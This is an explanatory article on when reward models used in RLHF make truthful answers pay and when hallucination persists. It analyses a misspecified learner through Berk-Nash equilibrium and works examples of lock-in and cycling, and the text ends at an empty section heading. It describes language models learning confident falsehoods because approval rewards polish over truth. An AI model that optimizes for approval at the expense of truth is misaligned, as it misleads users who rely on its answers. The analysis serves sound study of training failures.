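# When reward models make truthful answers pay, and when hallucination persists in language model training

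## How does a reward model come to reward true or false answers?

A language model is a program that writes text one fragment at a time, having learned from a very large body of writing which fragments tend to follow which. A fluent, confident answer that is false is usually called a hallucination. After this first round of learning, developers train the model further, and much of this later training uses a second model, the reward model, to score the language model's answers. The language model learns to give more of the kinds of answers that score well, including confident false ones if the reward model scores them highly.

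*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which borrows its tools from theoretical economics, argues that approving truth more often than falsehood is not always the right test of whether a reward model is accurate enough for training against it to leave only truthful answers. On this account, the outcome depends on both the reward model and what the language model is able to believe about the reward.

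### From preference labels to a score

A reward model learns from preference labels, each of which records which of two answers to the same prompt a reader preferred. OpenAI set the pattern with InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and every ranking was split into pairs, so nine answers yielded 36 labels. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that many teams new to the work now skip human labels and use judgments by AI models or somebody else's reward model.

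A preference label does not record whether the winning answer was true. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternatives shown, not correct, and sometimes every answer shown is wrong. The labels also depend on the labelers' instructions. When criteria conflicted, the InstructGPT team put helpfulness first during training, and asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

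The reward model is usually itself a language model, with a last layer that outputs a single number, the score. Developers fit it to the labels with the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns two scores into the probability that one answer beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of their difference. Equal scores give answer A an even chance of being preferred, a lead of 1 gives it a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible under this formula. If labelers pick a truthful answer over a particular falsehood in 70 of 100 comparisons, the best fit scores the truthful answer higher by ln(70/30), or about 0.85. If they pick it in only 30, the best fit scores the falsehood higher by the same amount,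 and the formula fits the labels equally well.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, and a score of 3 means nothing by itself. InstructGPT's developers shifted their scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero, but they could have chosen a different average.

A reward model's score depends on which features the preferred answers had in the labels, and on which of those features the model can detect in a new answer. If labelers look things up, their labels push the score towards accuracy, provided the reward model can tell accurate answers from inaccurate ones. Labelers in a hurry tend to reward features that make an answer look accurate, such as an exact date, an even tone or a lack of hedging, and the score shifts towards those. Many true answers also have these features, so a reward model can predict its labels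 quite well and still give a high score to a well-written false answer. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* that all five reward models they tested gave higher scores to wrong answers without a hedge than to wrong answers with one.

Some newer reward models write a critique or rationale before giving a verdict. *RightDiff* (2026) surveys these models, along with evidence that a correct verdict can rest on an unsound evaluation. This changes less about hallucination than one might hope, because the language model in training still receives a favorable or unfavorable judgment of its answer, and that judgment can still be wrong.

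### Training against the score

Once developers have a reward model, they use it to train the language model (the learner, from here on) by reinforcement learning. The learner answers prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and the training procedure adjusts the learner to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, to guard against over-optimising a flawed score.

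One widely used version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The learner generates a group of answers to the same prompt, 64 in *DeepSeekMath*, and GRPO adjusts each answer's score by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of four answers score 1 and the other two score 0, their adjusted scores are +1 and −1. Training then makes answers with above-average scores more likely and answers with below-average scores less likely.

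Reinforcement learning can exaggerate a preference in the labels. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) note in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that when the drift penalty is small and training runs to completion, the learner tends to collapse onto the single highest-scoring answer. If labelers favoured a falsehood by 70 to 30, the learner can therefore end up producing it almost every time.

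Training on preferences is now one part of a longer process. Lambert describes it alongside a newer method that uses verifiable rewards. In mathematics or programming, a program can often check the result, so developers can reward correctness without a model of anybody's preferences. Developers still use reward models for qualities that are hard to specify or check. Many ordinary factual questions also fall into this group because nobody has prepared an answer key.

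### What it means to approve an answer

A learner asked "When did the Suez Canal open?" could answer truthfully, "In November 1869, I think." It could also hallucinate an answer, such as "The Suez Canal opened to shipping on 4 March 1871, after twelve years of digging under Ferdinand de Lesseps." Or it could abstain by answering "I don't know."

The hallucinated answer is the best written of the three. Xu and colleagues draw the same contrast in their definitions. Their truthful response may be less fluent or may express appropriate uncertainty, while their hallucinated response is wrong but polished and confident. In their model of hallucination, the learner has only those two options. Abstention appears elsewhere in the paper, in a short discussion of deception, where "I do not know" is the honest alternative to a plausible falsehood.

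Adding abstention as a third answer allows majority preferences to form a cycle, which two answers alone cannot do. In a cycle, the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Liu and colleagues prove that no reward model can capture such preferences, since a single score puts all answers in one order, from best to worst.

The rest of the theory depends on two probabilities: p_T, the probability that the reward model approves the truthful answer, and p_F, the probability that it approves the false one. The learner receives a reward of 1 for approval and 0 otherwise. An ordinary reward model always gives the same sentence the same score, so the randomness must come from elsewhere, such as the many ways of wording "1869" or the choice of rival answer in a comparison.

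What counts as approval is less settled than the notation suggests. Xu and colleagues label the two outcomes "preferred" and "not preferred", but these labels leave unclear what the answer is being compared with.

Approval could be absolute, like the thumbs-up button under a chatbot's reply, in which case p_T and p_F can take any values. One reward model might approve both canal answers nine times in ten, and another might approve neither.

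Approval could also mean beating a fixed reference answer. InstructGPT's developers measured quality in this way when they counted how often labelers preferred a model's outputs to those of one baseline model. Here the choice of reference does a surprising amount of work. Suppose the truthful answer scores 1 and the false answer scores 0. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives these approval rates:

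| Score of the reference answer | p_T | p_F |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (a weak reference) | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 (in between) | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 2 (a strong reference) | 0.27 | 0.12 |

The reward model is the same in every row and always favours true answers. Yet both rates are above one half against the weak reference and below one half against the strong one. Any theory that relies on a cutoff of one half, as this one does, therefore needs a stated standard for approving an answer.

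Finally, approval could mean that one of the two answers beats the other. Then p_T and p_F must sum to one, because the false answer loses whenever the truthful one wins. A reward model that favours truth at all will then have p_T above one half and p_F below it. This reading fits the word "preferred" best, but Xu and colleagues cannot intend it in general, since much of their paper concerns cases where both rates are high or both are low. Those cases can arise only if approval is absolute or relative to some third answer.

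### Two different faults

A reward model can err by approving false answers or by failing to approve true ones. An ideal reward model would approve every true answer (p_T = 1) and no false ones (p_F = 0).

The other fault is in the learner. The theory treats the learner as an agent that has a hypothesis about how approval works, revises it with experience, and chooses the answer that looks best under it. A learner is misspecified if none of the hypotheses available to it matches the truth, so no amount of experience can correct it. Xu and colleagues study one simple case, the one-axis model, in which the learner assumes that the approval rates of the false and the true answer always sum to one. Under this assumption, if polish is rewarded then truth must not be, and vice versa. The learner can learn where the reward model lies on that single axis, but it cannot represent a reward model that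 approves both answers, or neither.

The opposite case is the informed learner, which has access to the true p_T and p_F and picks the answer with the higher rate.

| | Informed learner | Misspecified learner (one-axis model) |
|---|---|---|
| **Ideal reward model** | Settles on truth | Settles on truth, since rates of 1 and 0 do sum to one |
| **Imperfect reward model** | Settles on truth if p_T is higher than p_F, and on hallucination if p_F is higher | Can settle only on truth if p_T is above one half and p_F below it; otherwise hallucination can persist |

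The learner in the top right-hand cell is not strictly misspecified, because the one-axis assumption happens to be correct for an ideal reward model. The assumption is also correct for an imperfect reward model whose rates are 0.7 and 0.3, so whether the one-axis model is an error depends on the reward model's rates. Even an ideal reward model would not stop every conceivable learner from hallucinating. A learner that could only represent worlds in which polish scores higher than truth would keep hallucinating whatever scores it received.

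In Xu and colleagues' framework, "misspecification" means that the learner cannot represent the rewards it has to predict. Other authors use the word for faults in the reward itself, as Fein and colleagues do when they write of "reward misspecification" in reward models that go wrong. Xu and colleagues treat the reward model as part of the objective environment, so the learner has to predict its scores even when they are bad. A learner can therefore be perfectly specified while the reward model is very poor. If that reward model scores false answers higher than true ones, the learner predicts this correctly and hallucinates as a result.

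Xu and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to hallucination to the combination of an imperfect reward model and a misspecified agent. This is right where the reward model still favours truth, because an informed learner would have been safe there. But in the last case, where the reward model favours falsehood, the reward model alone is enough to create the vulnerability.

The learner's "picture" is a modelling device. GRPO raises and lowers probabilities according to scores, without storing an estimate of p_T or p_F. Whether a language model trained this way behaves as if it held a one-axis picture is an empirical question that cannot be answered from the mathematics.

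For a learner with the one-axis model, the truth is the only answer it can settle on if and only if the reward model approves the truthful answer more than half the time and the false answer less than half the time. Under any other pair of rates, including many that favour truth, hallucination can persist. Suppose the reward model approves the true answer, "1869", nine times in ten and the false answer, "1871", six times in ten. An informed learner chooses 1869 because it is approved more often. The one-axis learner may settle on either answer. If it settles on 1871, the approval it keeps receiving confirms its belief that this kind of answer is rewarded.

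## What makes an answer rationalizable for a learner with a wrong model?

Xu and colleagues' account of hallucination draws on an economic theory about people and firms that learn from experience but consider only inaccurate hypotheses. For instance, a taxpayer might assume that every extra pound is taxed at the same rate, when the rate rises with income. How much the taxpayer chooses to work also determines what evidence they get.

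The theory describes learning as a loop. An agent has a fixed set of models, each a complete hypothesis about how consequences depend on actions. It takes an action, observes the consequence, and shifts its belief towards whichever model best fits everything it has seen. It then takes the action that looks best under that belief, which produces the next piece of data.

### The best of several wrong models

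Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, use a coin to explain what "best fits" means. The coin is fair, but the agent considers only four models, in which it lands heads 25%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the time. The agent is Bayesian, meaning it gives more weight to models that made the observed tosses more probable. It can never conclude that the coin is fair, and with enough tosses it becomes almost certain that the chance of heads is 60%.

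The quantity that singles out 60% is the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL divergence). If the true probability of heads is q and a model puts it at θ, the divergence of the model from the truth is

KL = q ln(q/θ) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − θ))

This is the average gap, per toss, between the log-probability that the truth gives to what happened and the log-probability that the model gives it. It is zero only when the model is right. For the fair coin the four models compare as follows:

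| Model's probability of heads | KL divergence from the truth |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.144 |
| 0.30 | 0.087 |
| 0.60 | 0.020 |
| 0.90 | 0.511 |

Small gaps in divergence add up over many tosses. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the data are about 800 times as probable under the 60% model as under the 30% model, and the ratio grows exponentially with more tosses. The statistician Robert Berk proved in 1966 that Bayesian beliefs concentrate on the models with the smallest divergence even when every available model is wrong.

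Berk also found a case in which beliefs never settle. Suppose the agent thinks a fair coin's chance of heads must be either 25% or 75%, two models that fit the coin equally badly. Each head triples the odds in favour of 75% and each tail divides them by three, so the odds wander at random. The agent becomes nearly sure of one model, later nearly sure of the other, and keeps switching forever.

A coin lands the same way whatever the agent does. When consequences depend on actions, the agent's own habits enter the calculation, because the divergence becomes an average over actions:

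K(θ, σ) = Σ σ(a) × KL(Q(·|a) ‖ Q_θ(·|a))

Here σ(a) is the share of the time the agent takes action a, Q(·|a) is the true distribution of consequences after that action, and Q_θ(·|a) is the distribution model θ predicts. An action the agent never takes has zero weight, so a model can be very wrong about it and still count as a perfect fit.

### When behaviour and belief support each other

One of Esponda and Pouzo's examples is an overconfident worker whose average output is (ability + effort) × return. In a version with simple numbers, her ability and the true return are both 1, but she is certain that her ability is 2 and can learn only about the return. If her payoff is output minus half the square of her effort, her best effort equals the return she believes in. If she knew the truth, she would choose an effort of 1.

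Suppose the overconfident worker starts there too. She expects to produce 3 but produces 2. Since she never doubts her ability, she concludes that the return must be only 2/3, and she cuts her effort to 2/3. If she judges by her latest results alone, her next estimates are 0.625 and 0.619, and they approach 0.618. At that effort she produces 1.618 on average, which is what she expects under her model, since (2 + 0.618) × 0.618 is also 1.618. She now works too little, but she sees no reason to work harder because her results match her expectations.

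This resting point is a Berk-Nash equilibrium, a concept introduced by Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, which appeared in its final form in 2016. A pattern of behaviour σ is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if there is some belief that meets two conditions:

- every action that σ uses is optimal under the belief;
- the belief gives weight only to models that minimise K(θ, σ), the divergence for the data that σ itself produces.

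If the second condition required correct beliefs instead, this would be the ordinary Nash equilibrium. Esponda and Pouzo proved that when an agent's behaviour converges, it converges to a Berk-Nash equilibrium. They also proved that at least one such equilibrium exists when there are finitely many actions and consequences, although it may have to be a mixture of actions.

The worker would struggle to detect that her model is misspecified. Xu and colleagues offer a practical sign of misspecification, which is that some action has consequences that no available model can predict exactly. The worker would not see this sign, because for each level of effort some return fits her results perfectly, even though no single return fits her results at every level. The one-axis learner is in the same position, since it can always match the approval rate of whichever answer it is giving.

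Economists had earlier developed an equilibrium concept for agents whose beliefs are wrong even though their models include the truth. In a self-confirming equilibrium, which Battigalli, Fudenberg, Levine and others worked out in the late 1980s and early 1990s, each player's beliefs agree with everything the player observes but can be wrong about actions nobody takes. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (2026) shows how many such errors can persist when the set of models is correct. In one of its examples, a firm knows that outcomes lie on a straight line, and its best action equals the slope it believes the line to have. Suppose the true line is 10 + 10x. A firm that believes in 34 + 4x chooses x = 4, expects 50 and gets 50. The firm could learn the true line from a few trials at other values of x, but if it cares only about today's payoff, it has no reason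 to run them. The overconfident worker, by contrast, could never reach the right answer through more trials.

Berk-Nash equilibrium also permits errors about things the agent sees all the time. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) stresses that the equilibrium belief must minimise the divergence, but that the minimum can be above zero. When it is, the agent's favoured models mispredict the consequences of something it actually does.

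### A monopolist who never settles on a price

Esponda and Pouzo's main example of this, which follows Nyarko (1991), is a monopolist who can charge either 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high price, so average revenue is 68 or 20, respectively, and the monopolist should always charge 2.

The monopolist does not know these figures. It believes that average sales equal α − β × price, with α between 33 and 40 and β between 3 and 3.5. The line through the two true points has α = 42 and β = 4, both outside those ranges. For any line it considers possible, the monopolist prefers a price of 10 to a price of 2 when 10(α − 10β) is greater than 2(α − 2β), which simplifies to α greater than 12β.

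If the monopolist always charges 2, it sees sales of about 34. Only one permitted line passes through that point, the one with α = 40 and β = 3. This line predicts sales of 10 at the high price, for revenue of 100, so the monopolist raises its price.

If the monopolist always charges 10, it sells about 2 units and earns 20. Several permitted demand lines fit those sales, and all of them predict revenue between 53.6 and 60 at the low price, so the monopolist cuts its price. Because each price produces data that make the other look better, neither is an equilibrium.

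What remains is a mixture. The monopolist thinks sales vary around the line with normally distributed noise of a fixed size, and in that case minimising the KL divergence is the same as least squares. Let σ be the share of the time that it charges 10. When σ is small, the best-fitting line has α = 40 and

β = (3 + 92σ) / (1 + 24σ)

The monopolist is indifferent between the prices when α = 12β, so β must be 10/3, and solving for σ gives 1/36. The only Berk-Nash equilibrium is to charge 10 one time in 36 and 2 the rest of the time.

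The monopolist can follow this pattern without randomizing. Each period at the low price lowers its estimate of β towards 3, until the high price looks attractive, and each period at the high price raises the estimate again. Nyarko had shown that the price in this kind of problem never converges. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, showed that the frequency of each price can still converge, and in this example the share of periods at the high price tends to 1/36 with probability one. They also gave examples in which the frequencies don't converge either.

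In equilibrium the monopolist's expectations compare with its results like this:

| Price | Expected sales | Actual sales | Expected revenue | Actual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3 | 34 | 66.7 | 68 |
| 10 | 6.7 | 2 | 66.7 | 20 |

The monopolist repeatedly encounters a large error at the high price, but it can't detect the error from its total revenue. Thirty-five periods earning 68 and one earning 20 average 66.7, exactly what it expected to earn, because least squares picks the slope that makes expected and actual revenue agree on average.

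A real firm that kept expecting sales of nearly 7 and getting 2 might eventually abandon its straight-line model. The agent in this theory cannot, because it never considers that all its models might be wrong. Esponda and Pouzo think this assumption is natural when the agent has a bias it doesn't recognise, but less natural when the agent knows its models are approximations.

### Rationalizable actions

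An equilibrium describes where behaviour ends up if it settles, but proving that it settles is often hard, and sometimes it never does. *Berk-Nash Rationalizability* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2025) therefore proposes a weaker concept that applies whether or not behaviour settles. The idea comes from game theory, where an action is rationalizable if it survives the repeated removal of actions that no reasonable belief could justify.

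Their version uses a best-response operator, Γ. If an agent takes only actions in a set S, the proportions in which it takes them determine which models best fit the resulting data. Γ(S) contains every action that, for some choice of proportions, is optimal under some belief over the best-fitting models.

A set S is self-justifying if every action in S is also in Γ(S). An action is Berk-Nash rationalizable if it belongs to some self-justifying set. An action is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if it forms a self-justifying set by itself, as the worker's effort of 0.618 does. Every equilibrium action is therefore rationalizable, but a rationalizable action may need other actions in its set to justify it.

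The monopolist's two prices depend on each other in this way. The data from charging 2 justify charging 10, and vice versa, so neither price forms a self-justifying set alone. The set containing both prices is self-justifying, so both are rationalizable, although neither is an equilibrium by itself. Different beliefs can justify different prices in the set, so the concept suits an agent whose beliefs keep changing.

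The rationalizable actions are those that remain when Γ is applied repeatedly, starting from the set of all possible actions. If the overconfident worker can choose any effort from 0 to 2, data from efforts in that range, mixed in any proportions, lead her to believe the return is between 0.5 and 0.75. Her best effort equals the return she believes in, so only efforts from 0.5 to 0.75 survive the first round. Data from the surviving efforts narrow the range to between 0.6 and 0.636 in the second round, and to between 0.615 and 0.621 in the third. In the limit, the only effort left is 0.618. In the monopolist's case, the procedure stops at once with both prices still in the set.

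The main theorem of the 2025 paper connects this procedure to what a learner does over time. With probability one, every action that the learner takes infinitely often, or comes arbitrarily close to infinitely often, is Berk-Nash rationalizable. If only one action is rationalizable, behaviour must converge to it. We can therefore conclude, without simulating her learning, that the overconfident worker will settle on 0.618 however she begins, as long as her initial beliefs give some weight to every possible return.

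The theorem assumes a stationary environment, where the same action always has the same distribution of consequences. The agent must be a Bayesian learner whose choices become optimal for its beliefs in the long run. As Xu and colleagues restate the theorem, its beliefs must also concentrate on the models that best fit its past frequencies of action.

Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto derived essentially that last condition for agents with a finite number of actions, so it is less of an assumption than it sounds. Their result holds even if the frequencies never settle. The proof has its own technical conditions, the most intuitive of which is that none of the agent's models may treat a possible event as impossible. A model that gives the coin a 100% chance of heads would break this rule, because a single tail would permanently rule it out.

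### What "can persist" does not mean

The theorem implies that any action the agent keeps taking forever is rationalizable, but the agent need not keep taking every rationalizable action. Saying that a rationalizable action "can persist" should therefore be read as saying only that the elimination procedure cannot exclude it.

A learner with a wrong model may move away from an equilibrium belief even if she starts close to it. In an example from Frick, Iijima and Ishii, which Esponda and Pouzo retell, a person is learning whether her ability is low or high but underestimates how often success comes by luck. Once she is certain either way, she stops making any effort, and without effort her results contain no information about her ability. Both certainties are therefore equilibrium beliefs. But if her ability is in fact low and she is only almost certain of this, she still makes a little effort,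 and she succeeds more often than she expected because she underestimated luck. High ability explains the extra successes better, so her belief drifts away from the correct equilibrium.

Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack proved in 2021 that behaviour converges to an equilibrium action with high probability if that action is the only optimal choice under every belief that best fits the data it produces, and the agent starts with beliefs close enough to these. An agent that starts further away may end up behaving differently. When there are several such equilibria, the agent's initial beliefs and early luck can decide which one it reaches, and the rationalizable set does not show how likely each one is.

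The set of rationalizable actions also doesn't show how often an agent will take each one. Both of the monopolist's prices are rationalizable, yet it charges one 35 times as often as the other. An agent can even take an action infinitely often while the share of time it spends on that action shrinks to zero.

The theorem concerns only the infinite long run. An agent will eventually stop taking actions outside the rationalizable set, but the theorem doesn't limit how long this takes, so the agent could still take such actions in its first million choices.

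## When is truth the only answer the learner can settle on?

The one-axis learner has two possible answers and one unknown to learn, so we can find which answers are rationalizable for it with a few lines of algebra. Xu and colleagues prove their theorem for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong, and get the result on hallucination just by renaming the two actions. The honest correction becomes the truthful answer, and the sycophantic reply becomes the false one.

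### What the learner comes to believe

The unknown, θ, is the approval rate that the learner expects for a false answer. The expected rate for a true answer is 1 − θ, so a high θ means that the learner expects polish to earn more approval than truth.

A high θ becomes more plausible when the reward model approves a false answer or rejects a true one. The learner gives both events the same probability, θ, so they are equally good evidence, and each counts as one point for polish. Approval of a true answer and rejection of a false one both have probability 1 − θ, and each counts as one point for truth. In the learner's model, the probability of a point for polish is therefore θ whichever answer it chose.

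Let π_F be the share of the learner's answers that are false. False answers earn polish points at the rate p_F, and true answers earn them at the rate 1 − p_T. The overall rate, m, is therefore π_F p_F + (1 − π_F)(1 − p_T). Apart from terms that don't contain θ, the average KL divergence is

K(θ) = −m ln θ − (1 − m) ln(1 − θ)

Its slope is −m/θ + (1 − m)/(1 − θ), which is zero only at θ = m. The curve is convex, so this point is the minimum, and the best fit is

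θ* = π_F p_F + (1 − π_F)(1 − p_T)

The learner expects approval with probability θ* if it hallucinates and 1 − θ* if it tells the truth. It therefore hallucinates when θ* is above 0.5, tells the truth when θ* is below 0.5, and is indifferent at 0.5.

The best fit is a weighted average of p_F, what the learner would believe after giving only false answers, and 1 − p_T, what it would believe after giving only true ones. The rest of the theorem depends on where these two numbers lie relative to one half.

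### Four kinds of reward model

| Region | Example (p_T, p_F) | θ* after only true answers | θ* after only false answers | Rationalizable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth only (p_T > 0.5 > p_F) | (0.8, 0.3) | 0.2 | 0.3 | Truth |
| Hallucination only (p_F > 0.5 > p_T) | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.7 | 0.7 | Hallucination |
| Lock-in (both above 0.5) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.2 | 0.6 | Both, and each is stable alone |
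| Cycling (both below 0.5) | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.6 | 0.2 | Both, but neither is stable alone |

With rates of 0.8 and 0.3, every possible history gives a θ* between 0.2 and 0.3, and truth looks better at every value in that range. The elimination procedure therefore removes hallucination in its first round, and by Esponda and Pouzo's theorem the learner must converge to truth. A bad initial belief only delays convergence. Suppose the learner starts with a belief equivalent to 100 observations, 90 of which favour polish. It hallucinates at first, but only 30% of its new observations favour polish. After about 200 answers, the share of all observations favouring polish has fallen to half, and the learner switches to truth.

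With rates of 0.3 and 0.7, θ* is 0.7 whatever the learner does, and the learner can only settle on hallucination. These rates sum to one, so the learner's one-axis model is correct and the reward model alone causes the hallucination. Rates of 0.4 and 0.9 lead to the same behaviour, but they don't sum to one, so the learner's model is wrong as well.

A learner can get locked into hallucinating even when truthful answers win approval more often. Suppose truthful answers win approval 80% of the time and false answers 60%. A learner that always tells the truth infers that false answers would win approval only 20% of the time. That estimate is too low, but it does no harm because truth is still the better choice. A learner that always hallucinates infers that truthful answers would win approval only 40% of the time, so it keeps hallucinating. Both habits are Berk-Nash equilibria.

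**Cycling.** With rates of 0.4 and 0.2, a learner that always tells the truth wins approval 40% of the time and infers that a false answer would win it 60% of the time. Suppose it then switches entirely to false answers and judges only by the new results. It now wins approval 20% of the time and infers that truth would win it 80% of the time. Whichever answer the learner gives, the other looks better, as with the monopolist's two prices.

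Truth is the only rationalizable answer if and only if p_T is above 0.5 and p_F is below 0.5. A weighted average of p_F and 1 − p_T cannot exceed the larger of the two, so if both are below 0.5, no history can make hallucination the best choice. If p_F is at least 0.5, a history of hallucinated answers justifies hallucinating again. If p_F is below 0.5 and p_T is at or below 0.5, a history of true answers justifies hallucinating and a history of false answers justifies telling the truth. The two answers then form a self-justifying set, so hallucination remains rationalizable. Xu and colleagues state this result as Corollary 4.1, alongside the weaker condition for an informed learner.

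### Where the cutoff of one half comes from

The cutoff follows from the learner's wrong assumption that the two rates sum to one, which means they can be equal only when both are 0.5. A different wrong assumption would give a different cutoff.

Suppose a learner assumed that the approval rates for true and false answers sum to 1.3, while the reward model's real rates are 0.8 for true answers and 0.6 for false ones. When giving false answers, it would win approval 60% of the time, infer that truth would get 70%, and switch to truth. After only true answers, it would expect 50% for a false one, so it would stay there. Its model is still wrong, since the real rates sum to 1.4, yet it can settle only on truth. In general, the learner switches when its current kind of answer wins approval at a rate below half of the assumed sum. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that misspecification can take many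 forms and choose the one-axis model as a simple, representative case. Their theorem shows that this mistake can sustain hallucination, but a learner with a different mistake may settle only on truth in cases where the one-axis learner can keep hallucinating.

The standard for approval matters just as much, because the same scores can put a reward model in three different regions depending on the reference answer. For the reward model discussed earlier, whose approval rates changed with the reference, the learner can settle on either answer when the reference is weak and only on the truthful one when the reference is in between. When the reference is strong, neither answer is stable alone.

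### The tipping share

In the lock-in example, θ* equals 0.2 + 0.4π_F, which reaches 0.5 when 75% of the learner's answers are false. Setting θ* to 0.5 in the general formula gives the tipping share:

α* = (p_T − 0.5) / (p_T + p_F − 1)

Suppose the learner has a record of 1,000 scored answers. If 800 were false and 200 true, it has about 480 + 40 = 520 points for polish, so it hallucinates. If 700 were false and 300 true, it has about 420 + 60 = 480, so it tells the truth. A learner above the tipping share of 75% false answers adds more false ones, and a learner below it adds more true ones, so the record moves away from 75% in both cases.

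At exactly 75% the learner is indifferent, so this mixture is a third Berk-Nash equilibrium. Xu and colleagues don't list it because they define equilibrium only for single actions. The omission matters little here, because Esponda and colleagues prove that the frequency of actions converges to a repelling equilibrium with probability zero. They also prove that when beliefs and actions reinforce each other in this way, behaviour almost surely settles on a single action.

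Trying the truth occasionally leads the learner to favor it only if true answers make up more than 25% of the record. Suppose something forces the learner to answer truthfully 10% of the time. In 1,000 answers, the reward model approves 540 of the 900 false ones and 80 of the 100 true ones. Truth therefore wins approval 80% of the time and falsehood 60%, but the learner's model cannot represent that pattern. The learner counts the 540 approved false answers and the 20 rejected true ones as 560 points for polish, estimates that truth would win approval 44% of the time, and keeps hallucinating whenever it is free to choose.

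Making the learner far-sighted doesn't help either. A far-sighted agent will sometimes accept a worse result now to learn something useful for later. But under the one-axis learner's model, a false answer reveals exactly as much about θ as a true one, so experimenting has no expected benefit, however heavily the learner weights future results.

### How likely is lock-in?

The theorem doesn't give the odds that the learner settles on each answer, but they are easy to calculate from the points. The figures that follow are not in Xu and colleagues' paper. Suppose the learner starts with no preference between polish and truth. It then hallucinates whenever polish has more points, tells the truth whenever truth has more, and can pick at random when they are tied.

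With the rates still at 0.8 and 0.6, the learner hallucinates when polish is one point ahead, and each answer extends the lead with probability 0.6 and shortens it with probability 0.4. By the standard formula for such a random walk, the chance that the lead never disappears is 1 − 0.4/0.6, or one third. When truth is one point ahead, the corresponding chance is 1 − 0.2/0.8, or three quarters. From a level score, polish moves ahead 40% of the time and truth 60%. Together, these probabilities imply that the neutral learner ends up hallucinating forever with probability 8/35, or about 23%.

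If the learner starts with a belief worth ten extra points for polish, its chance of settling on polish rises to about 99%, while ten extra points for truth reduce that chance to less than one in a million. Xu and colleagues write that the outcome in this region may depend on initial conditions or chance. In this example, a modest initial bias outweighs chance almost completely.

The odds also change with the reward model. With p_T fixed at 0.8, a neutral learner has these chances of locking in to hallucination:

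| p_F | Chance of permanent hallucination |
|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0% |
| 0.51 | 3% |
| 0.60 | 23% |
| 0.70 | 38% |
| 0.80 | 50% |

Xu and colleagues describe safety as "a discrete phase" rather than a continuous function of reward. This is true of the set of rationalizable answers, which changes abruptly when p_F reaches 0.5, but the chance of lock-in does not jump there. A short training run also would not show a sharp difference between p_F values of 0.49 and 0.51. At 0.49, a learner that starts with a ten-point lead for polish will eventually stop hallucinating, but it needs 500 answers on average to lose that lead.

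Approving true answers more often reduces the risk of lock-in but does not remove it. If p_T rises from 0.8 to 0.95 while p_F stays at 0.6, the neutral learner's chance of lock-in falls from 23% to 14%. Some risk remains because a learner that gives only false answers never encounters the higher approval rate for truth. To rule out lock-in, the developers would have to lower p_F below one half.

### Cycling, and a hallucination rate of one quarter

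Xu and colleagues label the cycling region "No BNE" (no Berk-Nash equilibrium) and describe the behaviour there as a 2-cycle between the two answers. The label is correct only for single actions, as one of their figure captions specifies. The 2-cycle assumes a learner that judges entirely by the answer it has been giving most recently. Such a learner would alternate between batches of true and false answers, hallucinating half the time if the batches were equal in size.

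A learner that remembers all its data behaves differently. Xu and colleagues do not work this case out, but it follows from their lemma and the convergence results of Esponda and colleagues. With rates of 0.4 and 0.2, θ* equals 0.6 − 0.4π_F, and the tipping share is

α* = (0.4 − 0.5) / (0.4 + 0.2 − 1) = 0.25

If less than 25% of the learner's past answers are false, θ* is above 0.5, so the learner hallucinates and the share of false answers rises. If more than 25% are false, θ* is below 0.5, so the learner tells the truth and the share falls. The share therefore moves toward the tipping share of 25% from either side, whereas in the lock-in region it moves away from the tipping share. The difference comes from the sign of p_T + p_F − 1, which is positive when both rates are above one half and negative when both are below it.

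A true answer is approved 40% of the time, so on average it moves the score 0.2 points towards polish. A false answer is approved 20% of the time, so on average it moves the score 0.6 points towards truth. Three true answers therefore offset one false answer, and the learner hallucinates about a quarter of the time.

This mixture is a Berk-Nash equilibrium under the wider definition, which allows mixtures of actions. As with the monopolist's prices, the answers keep switching while the share of false ones almost surely converges to 1/4. Esponda and Pouzo prove convergence for the monopolist by showing that the frequency of the high price moves towards 1/36 from either side. The same argument works here with 1/4 in place of 1/36.

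The first example in the earlier paper by Esponda and colleagues is an even closer match. An agent chooses between two actions, one that produces a consequence of 1 with probability 3/4 and another that does so with probability 1/4, but it believes the probability is the same for both. The agent earns a reward from the first action when the consequence is 0 and from the second when the consequence is 1. If a consequence of 1 stands for a point for polish, this is exactly the one-axis learner facing a reward model with p_T and p_F both at 0.25. The agent never settles on one action, and the frequency of each converges to one half, which matches the tipping-share formula.

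These convergence results require that no model assign zero probability to a possible event, so θ must stay away from 0 and 1. Restricting it to the range from 0.01 to 0.99 is enough and doesn't change any of the four examples.

The cycling learner gets much stronger evidence against its model than the learner that has locked in to hallucination. At a share of 25%, the cycling learner expects 50% approval for either answer. It gets 40% for true answers and 20% for false ones, or 35% overall, and the gap between expected and actual approval never closes. The locked-in learner expects 60% approval and gets 60%. A learner that could abandon a model that kept failing would probably abandon the one-axis model in the cycling region, but would have no reason to in the lock-in region.

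### Rates of exactly one half

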